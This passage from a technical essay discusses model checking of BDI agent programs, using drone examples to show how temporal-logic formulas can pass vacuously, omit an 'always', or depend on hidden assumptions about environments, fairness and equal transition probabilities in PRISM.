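The run satisfies the formula even though the drone has delivered nothing. This conclusion is not in the study, but it follows from the CAN rules and the plans listed there. The check establishes that every run of the model ends in a delivery or a recovery, so it would be wrong to report that the drone always delivers. Requiring a delivery or a recovery is still sensible, and many designs could not guarantee even that.

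The formula can also hold when the agent handles a malfunction badly or not at all. Suppose both the sensor and the engine fail. The sensor-fault plan requires only a sensor fault, so both it and the parking plan apply, and CAN lets the agent choose either. If the agent chooses to fly home with a failed engine, and no precondition on that action rules this out, the model executes the action and records a success, which satisfies the formula. The agent also tests for malfunctions only while it is pursuing the goal of reaching the destination. If it learns of an engine fault just after arriving, the flight plan doesn't make it stop, and the formula still holds if it finishes the job without parking or sending its position.

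Whether such faults can occur in the model depends on how it represents the drone's surroundings. If they can, a designer who cares about delivery, recovery and speed has to write a separate formula for each.

| Requirement | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | AF(delivered ∨ fault) | Every run leads to a delivery or to a fault |
| Recovery from a sensor fault | AG(sensor_fault → AF(at_base ∨ engine_fault)) | After any sensor fault, the drone always gets home, unless the engine fails too |
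| Recovery from an engine fault | AG(engine_fault → AF(parked ∧ position_sent)) | After any engine fault, the drone always ends up parked, with its position sent |
| Deadline | AG ¬overdue | No fault ever goes thirty seconds without a recovery |

The plain formula `AF delivered` would correctly fail as soon as the model allowed one fault that ends the flight. If the weaker version in the table fails, a fault can't be the cause, because there is a run without any fault on which the package never arrives. The formula for engine faults would expose both of the gaps just described, each through a counterexample in which the agent knows about the dead engine and does something other than park.

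These formulas also refer to facts that the design may not yet record. The last action of a flight plan has to add the belief "delivered", and the agent has to record that it has parked and sent its position. The deadline requires a clock in the model, with "overdue" becoming true when thirty seconds have passed since a fault without a recovery. Counting X operators can't replace the clock, because internal steps have no fixed duration. If the model allows time to stop after a fault, "overdue" never becomes true in those runs, and they satisfy the deadline formula however badly the agent behaves.

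### Telling two tasks apart

The table of results has no entry for the version in which dust and photographs are separate tasks. With two tasks, φ₄ holds only when both are gone. A[F(φ₂ ∧ X φ₄)] would then mean only that the last task removed had succeeded, and the other could have failed earlier. Without identifiers for intentions, no formula can refer to each task separately.

Archibald and colleagues mention two workarounds for this that don't change the language. A programmer can end each task with a step that occurs nowhere else and check when that step disappears. Alternatively, the actions can add beliefs unique to their task, but the programmer must then know in advance which actions will run if the task succeeds and which if it fails. Both workarounds are easy to get wrong in a large program. Archibald and colleagues argue that giving every intention an identifier would be better.

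*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* does this for a drone that surveys a site together with a person. In the original language, an event disappears from the agent's records once the agent takes it up. The extended version keeps the event, with an identifier and one of four statuses: pending, active, success or failure. The status becomes "success" when the event's program is empty and "failure" when the program is stuck. A formula can therefore refer to the status of one task among several, and the human teammate can see how each is going.

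The agent also estimates its progress by dividing its position in the current sequence of steps by the sequence's length, counting the event and the choice of plan as steps. After the first of two actions, it has taken three of four steps, so it reports 75 per cent. If that action fails and the agent switches to a plan with three actions, it is at step two of five, so its estimate drops to 40 per cent.

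The retrieval drone changes slightly in this version. When the agent believes that it has parked, it creates a separate task to send its position to the teammate. The graph has only 44 states and 44 transitions, partly because the export leaves out many internal states. The paper reports that all its properties hold:

- A task in progress never has the status "pending".
- If a task's program runs to its end, the event eventually gets the status "success".
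- If the program gets stuck for good, the event eventually gets the status "failure".
- If the agent believes it has parked, it eventually adopts the task of sending its position.

Identifiers distinguish tasks from one another, but they don't change the meaning of "success". Under the paper's rules, a drone that parks with a dead engine has reached the end of a plan, so its retrieval task gets the status "success". A teammate who read only the status might wait for a package that is still at the pick-up point.

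The formula for the "success" property also has a flaw as printed. With the patterns replaced by words, it is

A[finished → F(succeeded ∧ ¬failed)].

The formula is missing the operator G. Without it, the condition "finished" applies only to the first state of each run, before the agent has started the task. The condition is false there, so the whole formula is true whatever happens afterwards. The surrounding text makes clear that the intended requirement is A[G(finished → F(succeeded ∧ ¬failed))]. The error may be only in the printed formula and not in the version run in PRISM. But if a reader copied the printed formula, the check would pass even for an agent that marked every finished task as a failure.

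### How often people get formulas wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of surveys on linear temporal logic (LTL) in which the most common mistake was leaving out an "always". LTL uses the operators G, F, X and U but has no path quantifiers, so each formula describes a single run. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning whose short introduction to LTL contained an error that nobody in the audience noticed.

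The questions came from a preliminary round with 90 students. Three more groups then translated English sentences into LTL, translated LTL into English, and judged whether given runs satisfied given formulas. The researchers in the table all knew LTL, and 22 of the 29 worked in formal methods or verification.

| Group | Wrong answers, English into LTL | Wrong answers, LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
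| 57 students on a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

In every group, participants made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. This matters because a designer has to write the formula before anyone can check it. For every writing question, at least one answer was missing a G, either at the front of the formula or around one of its parts.

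Other mistakes were harder to spot. One task was to write a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. Several people, including four of the researchers, wrote formulas like F(red ∧ X G ¬red). They seem to have assumed that F refers to the first red state, but it can refer to any red state, so the formula allows the light to turn red many times before it goes off for good. If a designer wrote "the drone opens its hatch exactly once" this way, a drone that opened it five times would pass the check.

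In the LTL-into-English questions, half of the 57 students and most of the 11 also misread "until", treating f U g as if g did not have to happen. Someone who makes this mistake could read "the hatch stays shut until the drone has landed" and not realise that the formula also requires the drone to land.

These surveys used short, abstract formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and the students all came from one course at one university. The students could not test their answers with a model checker, which might have caught some errors but, as Greenman and colleagues point out, not all of them. If a designer misunderstands the requirement and builds the same misunderstanding into the system, the system satisfies the mistaken formula and the checker finds no counterexample.

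### Judging whether a formula is enough

A correctly translated formula may still not guarantee what its readers want. The retrieval drone's formula, for example, is precise but allows runs without a delivery. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people judge whether a formula guarantees what they want. The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical measurements to the usual operators.

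The 62 participants were mostly members of the public, with some specialists recruited from formal methods research groups. Each saw 30 scenes from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a formula that constrained the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game for blue, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula.

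On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every formula without reading it could have expected to score about 50 per cent. Participants judged valid formulas correctly more often than not, but they made the more dangerous mistake of misjudging most of the formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there, which would confirm that a good run existed (E) when the question was about all runs (A).

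Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree did not significantly affect accuracy, although people preferred the English. Longer and more deeply nested formulas were not significantly harder either, but all the formulas were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

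It would be unfair to apply the 45 per cent figure to professional verifiers, because the task was new to everyone, most participants had no relevant training, and a wrong answer cost them only 67 cents. The bias towards approval is better supported. Siu and colleagues also found signs of it among people who knew LTL when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data. They also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

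Practice does not seem to solve the problem quickly. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same short title, compared ordinary instruction, active learning without feedback, and active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The three conditions did not differ significantly, so the higher score is not evidence that the exercises worked.

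### Borrowing formulas from a catalogue

Designers rarely need to write a formula from scratch. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) collected 555 requirements from at least 35 sources, including hardware, avionics, databases and communication protocols. Of these, 511 (92 per cent) fitted one of eight patterns. "Absence" means that something never happens, "universality" that something is always true, and "response" that one thing always leads to another. These three patterns made up about 80 per cent of the collection, and response alone accounted for 245 requirements.

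Each pattern comes with formulas in several logics, and the user fills in the events. It also has a scope, such as the whole run, the part before an event, or the part between two events. The LTL formula for the response pattern over a whole run is G(p → F q). A designer who substitutes "engine fault" for p and "parked with position sent" for q gets the recovery requirement, with the G already included.

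More than half of the collection came from Dwyer and colleagues or from their collaborators and students, which might have biased the result in the patterns' favour. But the most common patterns ranked in the same order among the 251 requirements from outsiders. *Specifying Temporal Patterns*, which describes the specification language of the verification tool Bandera, reports a later count of more than 600 requirements, over 94 per cent of which fit the patterns. In Bandera a user can write that one condition "leads to" another, and the tool produces the LTL formula.

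General patterns don't cover everything that people ask of robots, such as the order in which to visit places. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, went through 306 robotics papers, extracted 245 requirements, and distilled a catalogue of 22 patterns. One of their examples shows why even an expert might want it. Suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen and then the office. The natural formula is

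F(kitchen ∧ F office).

The "sequenced visit" pattern requires the robot to visit the office after the kitchen, but it also allows the robot to visit the office first. To forbid that, the designer has to add (¬office) U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been to the kitchen. The catalogue lists the stricter version as a separate pattern, "ordered visit", so the designer has to notice that there is a choice.

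Three of the reaction patterns differ only in timing. In an instantaneous reaction, G(p → q), the response occurs in the same state as the trigger. In a prompt reaction, G(p → X q), it occurs in the next state, and in a delayed reaction, G(p → F q), it occurs at the same time or later. A drone's recovery usually calls for the delayed version, because on the CAN models the prompt version would require the drone to have recovered after one internal step, which may be only a comparison of two beliefs.

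To test the catalogue's coverage, two of the authors independently matched it against 436 requirements from robot development tools and could express 370 of them. At least one of the two judged 102 of these to be ambiguous. For another 156, neither saw any ambiguity, yet they chose different patterns. They agreed on the remaining 112. Menghi and colleagues take this as evidence that patterns reduce ambiguity, since each choice of patterns has one exact meaning. Many of the requirements were ambiguous to begin with, and careful readers missed more than half of the ambiguity. A designer can therefore ask a colleague to pick patterns for the same requirement. If their choices differ, the requirement needs another look before anyone runs a check.

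The catalogue accounts for 1,154 of the 1,251 existing formulas that Menghi and colleagues collected. They inspected the patterns by hand and tested them on random building layouts, in a simulator and on real robots. None of these studies measured whether designers who use patterns make fewer mistakes. Dwyer and colleagues believed they do, but acknowledged that they had only anecdotes and that a real answer would take experiments with people. Twenty years later, Menghi and colleagues still listed user studies as future work. The case for patterns is therefore indirect, based on the fact that they supply the parts of a formula that people most often leave out.

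### Testing the formula itself

A designer can't use a catalogue to decide whether "delivered" or "delivered or recovered" is the right requirement, but can try a formula on examples to see what it allows. Greenman and colleagues suspect that some of their participants would have avoided errors if the survey had also asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a formula, and asking people to choose between several formulas instead of approving a single one.

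Another way is to break the design on purpose and repeat the check. Suppose the designer of the retrieval drone deletes the last step, retrieval, from all three flight plans. The drone now flies to its destination, does nothing there, and reaches the end of its plan. A[F(φ₂ ∧ X φ₄)] still holds, so it does not check delivery. AF(delivered ∨ fault) fails, and the counterexample is a flight with no fault that ends without a package. The test takes a few minutes on a graph of this size and works equally well whether a person or a language model wrote the formula.

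## Modelling the surroundings so that faults can occur

The retrieval drone starts by believing that its sensor and engine work. Neither recovery plan can run until one of those beliefs changes. Archibald and colleagues describe the surroundings in this model as "self-static", meaning that they change only when the agent changes them. A fault can therefore arise only if the designers listed it among the effects of one of the drone's own actions.

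Archibald and colleagues don't print those effects, but point readers to an online archive for the models. The details they do print narrow the possibilities. An action in this version of CAN has one fixed set of effects, so "navigate path 1" can't break a sensor on some flights but not on others. Each flight plan also contains a goal that restarts until the drone believes that it has arrived or that something is broken. The removal formula would fail if this goal restarted forever. Since the formula holds, every flight plan must produce one of those two beliefs.

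The three paths may represent three outcomes, such as an arrival, a sensor fault and an engine fault, in which case both recovery plans ran during the check. If all three paths end in an arrival, the formula still holds even though neither plan ran. The paper alone does not show which of these happened.

A very short check would:

E[F sensor_malfunc]

One check tests whether, on some run, the agent at some point believes a sensor has failed. A second check does the same for the engine. If either check fails, the matching recovery plan never runs in the model, so a successful verification is no evidence that the plan works.

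In this formula, the designer has to restrict the pattern for "sensor_malfunc" to the region for the agent's beliefs. The plan library is also part of every diagram, and the plan for a sensor fault contains "sensor_malfunc" as its condition. A pattern applied to the whole diagram would therefore match from the first state, even if the sensor could never fail.

### Passing because nothing happens

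Suppose the sensor can't fail in the model, and the designer checks AG(sensor_fault → AF at_base), which means "after any sensor fault, the drone always gets home". The result is a vacuous pass, in which the formula holds only because its trigger never occurs. It would still hold if at_base were replaced with any other condition.

If faults cannot occur in the model, the model checker prints "true", just as it would for a drone that recovers from every fault. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi point out that most tools supply no evidence when a formula holds. They describe a growing awareness that a pass may also hide an error in the model or the requirement.

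Vacuous passes are common in practice. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, who published an early method for detecting them in 1997, reported that typically 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always indicated a real problem in the design, the requirement or the model of the environment. This evidence comes from hardware rather than autonomous agents, but those engineers wrote formulas professionally, so I would be surprised if agent designers did better.

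In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi define vacuity more broadly, counting any formula that holds and would still hold if the designer made it stricter. The simplest way to make a response property stricter is to replace the reaction with something impossible. AG(sensor_fault → false) is true only if no sensor ever fails, so if it passes, the original pass was vacuous. Beer and colleagues also had their tool produce an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the formula non-trivially. For the drone, this would be a flight with a fault and a recovery, which the designer could read step by step.

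The broader definition also covers cases that have no trigger, such as the delivery requirement AF(delivered ∨ fault). If the formula still passes without "∨ fault", every run reaches a delivery. This drone gives up the delivery after a fault in flight, so the pass suggests that no such fault can occur in the model.

Some vacuous passes are harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, note that users find many vacuity warnings highly informative and others meaningless, which qualifies IBM's "always". For example, AG(collision → AF alarm) passes vacuously on a drone that never collides with anything, and never colliding is what the designer wants. A tool can't distinguish this case from the broken-sensor case, so the designer has to decide which triggers should be possible and check each one with a formula like E[F sensor_malfunc].

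### Arbitrary inputs and requirements about beliefs

One way to make faults possible is to have the model checker supply them in every combination. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) identify from the program which perceptions the agent can receive. The model checker then explores all combinations of these perceptions, with no rules about which can follow which.

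In one example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a collapsed building for a survivor on a three-by-three grid. The robot learns about the survivor only through its sensors. They explain that without a source of perceptions, they could have checked only how it behaves when it sees nobody. They solved this by having the checker try both "a person is here" and "nobody is here" whenever the robot requests its perceptions. The retrieval drone may have the same problem with faults.

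Hardly any statement about the world can pass verification under these conditions, because the survivor can appear in one square and then vanish. Dennis and colleagues therefore check what the agent believes and chooses. "Nothing bad ever happens" becomes "the agent never believes that something bad happens". They replace the formula G ¬bad with G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". Strictly, this formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, which is a stronger requirement than not believing that something bad is happening.

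For a drone, "it never flies with a broken engine" would become "it never flies while believing that its engine is broken". The designer can hope to guarantee the second version because the program determines how the drone acts on its beliefs. However, a drone that flies without detecting that its engine is failing also satisfies this version.

Dennis and colleagues connect the robot's beliefs to the world through separately stated assumptions. They assume that the robot's sensors report a person exactly when one is in the same square, that its motors take it where it believes it is going, and that the survivor stays still. From these assumptions and the checked properties of the program, they prove that the robot finds the survivor. They stress that the proof fails if the survivor can move. The theorem states this condition explicitly, whereas it would be easy to overlook in the code of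 a simulated building.

Their larger example is a satellite that has to take up a position in a formation. It has three thrusters, called x, y and z, each with two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one bursts. They wrote assumptions such as these:

- **Plan execution succeeds:** G(the agent executes a plan → F the agent believes it is in position).
- **Changing the line succeeds:** G(the agent changes a thruster's fuel line → F the agent no longer believes the thruster is broken).
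- **No irreparable breaks:** G(the agent believes a thruster is broken → G the agent does not believe it has aborted because of thruster failure).

| Faults the model allows | Assumptions | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Planning and plan execution succeed | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Any thruster can break | Planning succeeds | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
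| Only thruster x can break | Planning, plan execution and line changes succeed; no irreparable breaks | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

Allowing faults multiplied the number of states by about 500. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove the conclusion in the last row for all three thrusters, but the extra conditions made the problem too large to build in reasonable time. The assumption about irreparable breaks also needs scrutiny, because aborting is the agent's own action. To that extent, the last check shows only that a satellite that doesn't abort reaches its position.

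Assumptions can cause a vacuous pass. If the model never delivered a plan to the satellite, the assumption "planning succeeds" would be false on every run in which the agent requested a plan, so any property checked under that assumption would hold on those runs. A designer can guard against this by checking that at least one run includes the request and meets all the assumptions.

The satellite study also gives good evidence that checking with arbitrary inputs finds real mistakes. The developers had already tested the code on physical models in a laboratory and in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures at chosen points. Model checking still led them to add plans for situations such as a thruster breaking after the agent had aborted, or a repaired thruster breaking again. A tester has to think of the second fault before inserting it, whereas the model checker tries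 it as one of all the possible inputs.

Allowing arbitrary perceptions produces a large graph and some strange situations. In a cruise-control example, the checker included the case of a driver braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues note that a malfunctioning sensor could report this, so it is debatable whether the case is unrealistic. In the satellite model, they simplified by treating reasoning as instantaneous, so perceptions change only when the agent acts. The check therefore does not cover faults that occur while the agent is still choosing between plans.

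### An automaton for the weather

A designer who knows something about the agent's surroundings can write it down as rules. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald and colleagues do this by extending CAN with an environment model, which describes how the surroundings can change. An environment state Θ is a set of facts and new requests that can't contain both a fact and its negation. A function δ gives each state a finite set of possible successors. The states and δ form a nondeterministic automaton, which is a small transition system.

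In each cycle of the combined model, the environment moves to one of its possible next states, the agent replaces its beliefs with the facts it finds there, and then the agent takes one step. Actions now change the environment instead of changing beliefs directly, and the agent learns of the effect when it next looks. This allows for a person undoing what the drone has just done. But the agent perceives the whole environment correctly, so this model has no faulty sensors or hidden facts.

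The example is a drone that searches an area for an object of interest, such as a missing person, and returns to base once it has detected one. If the weather turns harsh, it should park and wait. The environment begins calm, with nothing to detect and a request to patrol. It then follows these rules:

| Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Calm, nothing to detect | Harsh weather, an object, both or neither appears |
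| Harsh, nothing to detect | An object appears, or nothing changes |
| Calm, object present | The weather turns harsh, or nothing changes |
| Harsh, object present | Nothing changes |
| Harsh, and the drone has waited | The weather clears |

The conditions printed for the last row overlap with those for the other harsh situations, but the accompanying text makes clear that waiting is meant to end the bad weather.

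The drone's program has an outer goal, to detect an object, followed by the action "return". The outer goal contains an inner one, which repeats the patrol action until the weather is harsh. The drone then pauses by activating its parking mode, if it hasn't already, and waiting.

Archibald and colleagues required that the drone never return to base in harsh weather. With φ₁ for "harsh weather" and φ₂ for "returned", they wrote

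¬E[F(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ ∧ X X φ₂)].

No run may contain a state where the weather is harsh and the drone has not returned, followed two states later by one where it has. The formula has two X operators because the agent needs one step to act and another to perceive the effect. Counting steps is less risky here than in the earlier drone models because the exported graph hides many of the internal steps.

The original design failed in two ways. In one, the drone is patrolling when the weather turns harsh, so it starts to park. Before it has finished waiting, an object becomes detectable. Detection is the success condition of the outer goal, and CAN stops everything inside a goal as soon as that goal's success condition holds. The agent therefore stops waiting, moves on to "return" and flies home through the harsh weather.

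The other failure begins in calm weather. The drone detects an object, and the outer goal ends. The weather turns harsh before the next step, but the plan now contains only "return", and nothing makes the agent consider the weather again. Simulation would expose this fault only if the weather happened to change in that gap.

The repair changes the outer goal so that it succeeds only when an object is detected and the weather is not harsh, which stops a detection from interrupting the pause. It also makes the return a separate goal with the same structure as the patrol. The agent tries to return, pauses when the weather is harsh, and then tries again until it is back at base in calm weather. CAN tests a goal's conditions before each step inside it, so the agent now checks the weather before setting off.

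| | Original design | Repaired design |
|---|---|---|
| Never returns in harsh weather | fails | holds |
| Always completes the task | fails | fails |
| Registers a request | holds | holds |
| Takes up a registered request | holds | holds |
| States | 167 | 282 |
| Transitions | 242 | 373 |
| Time to build the graph | 54 s | 129 s |

The failure of the original design shows that the formula can detect the mistake. The result for the repaired design is open to some doubt. The printed pattern for φ₂ matches "returned" without specifying a region of the diagram, and the repaired program contains "returned" in the new goal's success condition. If the encoding stores it there under the same name, φ₂ is true in every state, so ¬φ₂ is never true and the formula holds whatever the drone does.

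This may well not have happened. In the earlier patrol model, Archibald and colleagues gave a compound condition its own name, which would avoid the accidental match. The CAN rules also give an independent reason to expect the repair to work. Still, checking E[F(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂)] on the repaired model would quickly settle the question.

The successful check also covers less than its English description suggests. The model treats "return" as a single action, so the drone is either still out or already home, and the graph cannot represent a storm that begins halfway through the flight. The check establishes only that the drone doesn't set off for base in harsh weather.

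### Why the task may never end

Both designs fail A[F φ₃], where φ₃ means the agent has completed its task. Archibald and colleagues found two kinds of endless run. In one, no object ever appears, and the drone patrols forever. In the other, the weather clears while the drone waits but turns harsh again whenever the drone is about to patrol or return.

The endless patrol is hardly a flaw in the agent. A search drone without a battery limit should keep searching if there is nobody to find, so the completion requirement is too strong. The endless storms, however, don't resemble any plausible weather, and no change to the plans could prevent that case while also keeping the drone out of storms.

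A designer can exclude such runs with a fairness assumption, which rules out endless runs in which some possible event is postponed forever. Here the assumption must guarantee a calm spell that lasts until the drone has finished. Assuming only that the weather clears again and again is too weak, because the weather already does that in the endless run.

A stronger assumption covers every choice in the model. A run that visits a state infinitely often must also take each possible step from that state infinitely often. In a finite model, such a run eventually completes the task, provided that completion stays reachable from every state the drone can be in before then. The designer can check this condition with AG EF done, where *done* marks a task that is over. A CTL formula can't express fairness as a premise, so Clarke, Emerson and Sistla built it into their algorithm, which considers only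 the fair paths.

For the search drone, the assumption means that there is always someone to find and that the weather always eventually holds for long enough. The first part is false for some real searches. The second is reasonable, but "eventually" could mean after ten thousand storms, and the model does not include battery drain. A pass under fairness therefore puts no limit on the number of steps. No finite flight log can refute the assumption, so it is poorly suited to monitoring in operation.

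It is often clearer to put the condition in the requirement itself:

A[(F detection ∧ F G ¬harsh_weather) → F done]

This means the drone completes its task on every run in which an object appears at some point and the weather eventually stays calm. Dennis and colleagues' assumptions about the satellite work the same way. For example, "Plan execution succeeds" excludes runs in which the satellite carries out a plan and never believes that it has arrived. Anyone who reads the formula can see which assumptions the result depends on and can object to them.

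### Two formulas without "always"

The two remaining rows of the results table concern requests. Archibald and colleagues wanted to show that whenever a new request appears in the environment, the agent eventually registers it among its desires, and that it then eventually takes it up. They use φ₄ for a patrol request in the environment, φ₅ for the same request among the agent's desires, and φ₆ for an empty set of desires. The printed formulas are

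A[φ₄ ⇒ F φ₅] and A[φ₅ ⇒ F φ₆].

Both lack a G, like the printed "success" formula for the drone that works with a human teammate, so their conditions apply only to the first state. This too is an observation about the printed text, and Archibald and colleagues may have run different formulas. To match the description, the formulas should be

A[G(φ₄ ⇒ F φ₅)] and A[G(φ₅ ⇒ F φ₆)].

For the formula about registering a request, the omission makes little difference in this model. The patrol request is in the environment at the start, so φ₄ is true there and the check is not vacuous. The printed rules never generate another request.

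The formula about taking up the request is more seriously affected. At the start, the request is still in the environment and the agent's desires appear to be empty, so φ₅ is false and the formula holds even for an agent that ignores its desires for ever. The corrected version would very probably hold too, because the agent has nothing else to do once it has registered the request, but the printed formula doesn't establish this.

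A second request would be a much harder test. Under the printed rules, the agent removes a request from the environment on perceiving it, then holds the request as a belief until it registers it as a desire. If the agent instead uses its next step to continue a task already under way, it replaces all its beliefs in the following cycle with the current environment, which no longer contains the request. Unless the implementation prevents this, the request is lost before the agent registers it.

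A person who asked a busy drone to search a second area could therefore get no response. The corrected formula would catch this only if δ had a rule that lets a request arrive during a patrol, and the printed rules don't include one.

### Faults that stay and faults that clear

The retrieval drone could have the same kind of environment. In the simplest version, the sensor and the engine can each fail at any moment, and a broken part stays broken. That gives four environment states, from both parts working to both broken, and E[F sensor_malfunc] is true.

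The removal formula should still hold in the form A[F(φ₂ ∧ F φ₄)], where φ₂ again means a finished program and φ₄ means no remaining tasks. A permanent fault always makes the condition of at least one recovery plan true, so the agent has a plan it can choose, as long as the recovery actions have no unprinted preconditions that could block them. The requirement that the drone parks and sends its position after any engine fault would fail, for example, if the engine breaks just after the agent has chosen to fly home with a faulty sensor.

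Now suppose that a broken sensor can start working again, as it might with a loose connection. The printed plans and the CAN rules then allow this run:

1. The drone takes off on one of its three paths. The sensor cuts out, so the goal of reaching the destination fails and the flight plan is stuck.
2. Before the agent chooses a backup, the sensor recovers. The plan for returning to base requires a sensor fault, so it no longer applies. The other two flight plans do.
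3. The agent chooses one of them. Its first step is to take off, although the drone is already in the air.
4. The sensor cuts out and recovers in the same way on both remaining paths.
5. Only the two recovery plans are left, and neither applies because nothing is broken. The task fails, and the agent drops it in mid-flight.

If "take off" requires the drone to be on the ground, the agent runs out of plans even sooner. Either way, adding one rule about the sensor makes the removal formula fail, even though the agent is unchanged. The designer could fix this by adding a landing plan that requires only that the drone is airborne.

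The agent's program doesn't determine whether sensor faults clear, so the designer has to ask whoever knows the hardware. If nobody knows, including both possibilities in the model is safer, since the extra runs can cause a false alarm but not a false pass.

### What "all possible environments" means

Archibald and colleagues describe their method as covering "all possible agent behaviours in all possible environments". These environments are the ones the automaton generates. For the search drone, they are the sequences of weather and detections that the five rules allow, together with the effects of the drone's own actions.

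The rules leave out many events that could happen. Bad weather ends only after the drone has waited, so a storm never passes while the drone is still activating its parking mode. An object never moves out of range once it has appeared. Nobody carries the drone away from base after it has returned, although the extended language could represent this. The battery, engine and sensor never fail, because the automaton includes no facts about them.

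A designer could drop the rules and let any combination of the listed facts follow any other, as Dennis and colleagues do with perceptions. A pass would then hold for any automaton with the same facts and the same cycle of looking and acting, but many correct designs would fail. For example, if "returned" could become true by itself, the check would include a case where a person carries the parked drone home through a storm, which violates the requirement about harsh weather. Rules remove such false alarms, but each rule is an assumption that can hide a real failure.

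An advantage of the automaton is that these assumptions fit into a few lines, which a pilot or a maintenance engineer can read and dispute without knowing any temporal logic. A fair report of the result would include them: the repaired drone does not set off for base in harsh weather, provided that it perceives the weather correctly before every step and that the weather and the objects follow the five rules.

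## What equal transition probabilities leave intact and what they distort

The retrieval drone's designers had no figures on how often a sensor or an engine fails, but the graph they checked had a probability on every transition. Archibald and colleagues exported it from BigraphER to PRISM, the only model checker whose format BigraphER supported at the time, "by assuming all transitions occur with equal probability".

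The export turned the graph into a Markov chain, a transition system in which every step has a fixed probability and the probabilities out of each state add up to one. If a state has two successors, each gets 1/2, and if it has four, each gets 1/4. These probabilities depend only on how many arrows leave a state, not on anything about the engines or sensors. Whether that matters depends on which property the designer is checking.

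### Verdicts that ignore the numbers

PRISM can compute probabilities, but it also accepts formulas that begin with A or E. Its manual page *Non-probabilistic Properties* defines both letters in the usual way and includes an example with the same form as the drone formula.

The paths of a Markov chain are the sequences of states that its transitions allow. If a designer replaces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 with 0.999 and 0.001, the set of paths stays the same, so every A or E formula keeps its value. Archibald and colleagues used only such formulas, so the equal probabilities don't affect their verdicts on the drones.

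The exception is a probability of zero, which amounts to deleting the transition. An A formula may then pass only because the run that would violate it is missing.

PRISM counts every path, however improbable, when it checks these formulas. In one example from its manual, two processes compete for a lock. The requirement that a waiting process eventually gets the lock fails, because the other process can take it again and again. According to the manual, PRISM makes no fairness assumptions about such choices.

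At dead ends, PRISM follows the usual convention of repeating the final state, by adding a transition from the state to itself with probability 1. It also prints a warning, since dead ends sometimes come from modelling errors, as PRISM's *Loading And Building A Model* explains. An agent that has finished its only task may well stop in a dead end, so the warning alone doesn't point to a mistake. The designer can look for the harmful kind with

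E[F(deadlock ∧ ¬done)],

where "deadlock" is PRISM's built-in label for dead ends and "done" is a label the designer defines. If the formula is true, some run gets stuck with the task unfinished.

### Finishing with probability one

A designer may accept that a drone could in principle fail forever, as long as the probability of this is zero. The designer then requires the drone to finish "with probability one". Joost-Pieter Katoen recalls that the first papers on automatic verification of probabilistic models, published soon after model checking began in 1981, concentrated on this kind of requirement.

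Suppose a drone tries to dock on a charging pad, and tries again whenever it misses. With equal weights, each try succeeds with probability 1/2. The chance of missing n times in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the drone eventually docks with probability one. But the graph still contains the path on which it misses every time, so in PRISM's notation A[F docked] is false even though P≥1[F docked] is true.

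Lecture slides from TU Graz (2021) use a chain in which a sender loses a message with probability 1/10 and resends it after each loss. Equal weights would raise the loss rate to 1/2, but the sender would still deliver the message with probability one, and some path would still never deliver it. The same is true for any success chance above zero and below one.

In a chain with finitely many states, the drone finishes with probability one if and only if it can still reach *done* from every state it can enter before finishing.

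To see why, suppose the condition holds and the chain has n states. A shortest route to *done* never repeats a state, so every unfinished state has a route of fewer than n steps. Each of these routes has a positive probability, and since there are finitely many states, we can let c be the smallest of these probabilities. Wherever the drone is, it has at least a chance c of finishing within the next n steps. The chance that it is still unfinished after k stretches of n steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. If the condition fails, the drone has a positive chance of entering a state from which it can never finish.

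The argument only needs c to be positive, so the exact transition probabilities don't matter. When a finished task stays finished, the criterion is the CTL formula AG EF done, which was true of the toy retry design even though AF done was false. PRISM also uses this by default, first searching the graph for states where the answer is 0 or 1 and then doing arithmetic only on the rest.

RWTH Aachen's *Advanced model checking* states that runs are fair with probability one, so probabilities serve as a fairness assumption here. The search drone that failed "always completes the task" would therefore pass "completes the task with probability one", provided completion stays reachable.

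That pass would depend on a calm spell always having the same positive chance of lasting, whatever has happened before. Exporting the graph with equal weights makes this assumption implicitly. A pass on all paths does not need it, and would hold even if somebody were deliberately blocking the charging pad.

### Why the number of states has to be finite

The PRISM manual introduces the tool with a random walk. A marker starts at position 0 and moves one place forward or back, each with probability 1/2, until it reaches position 10. It can't go below 0. The manual checks that the marker reaches position 10 with probability 1, then computes the probability of doing so within k steps.

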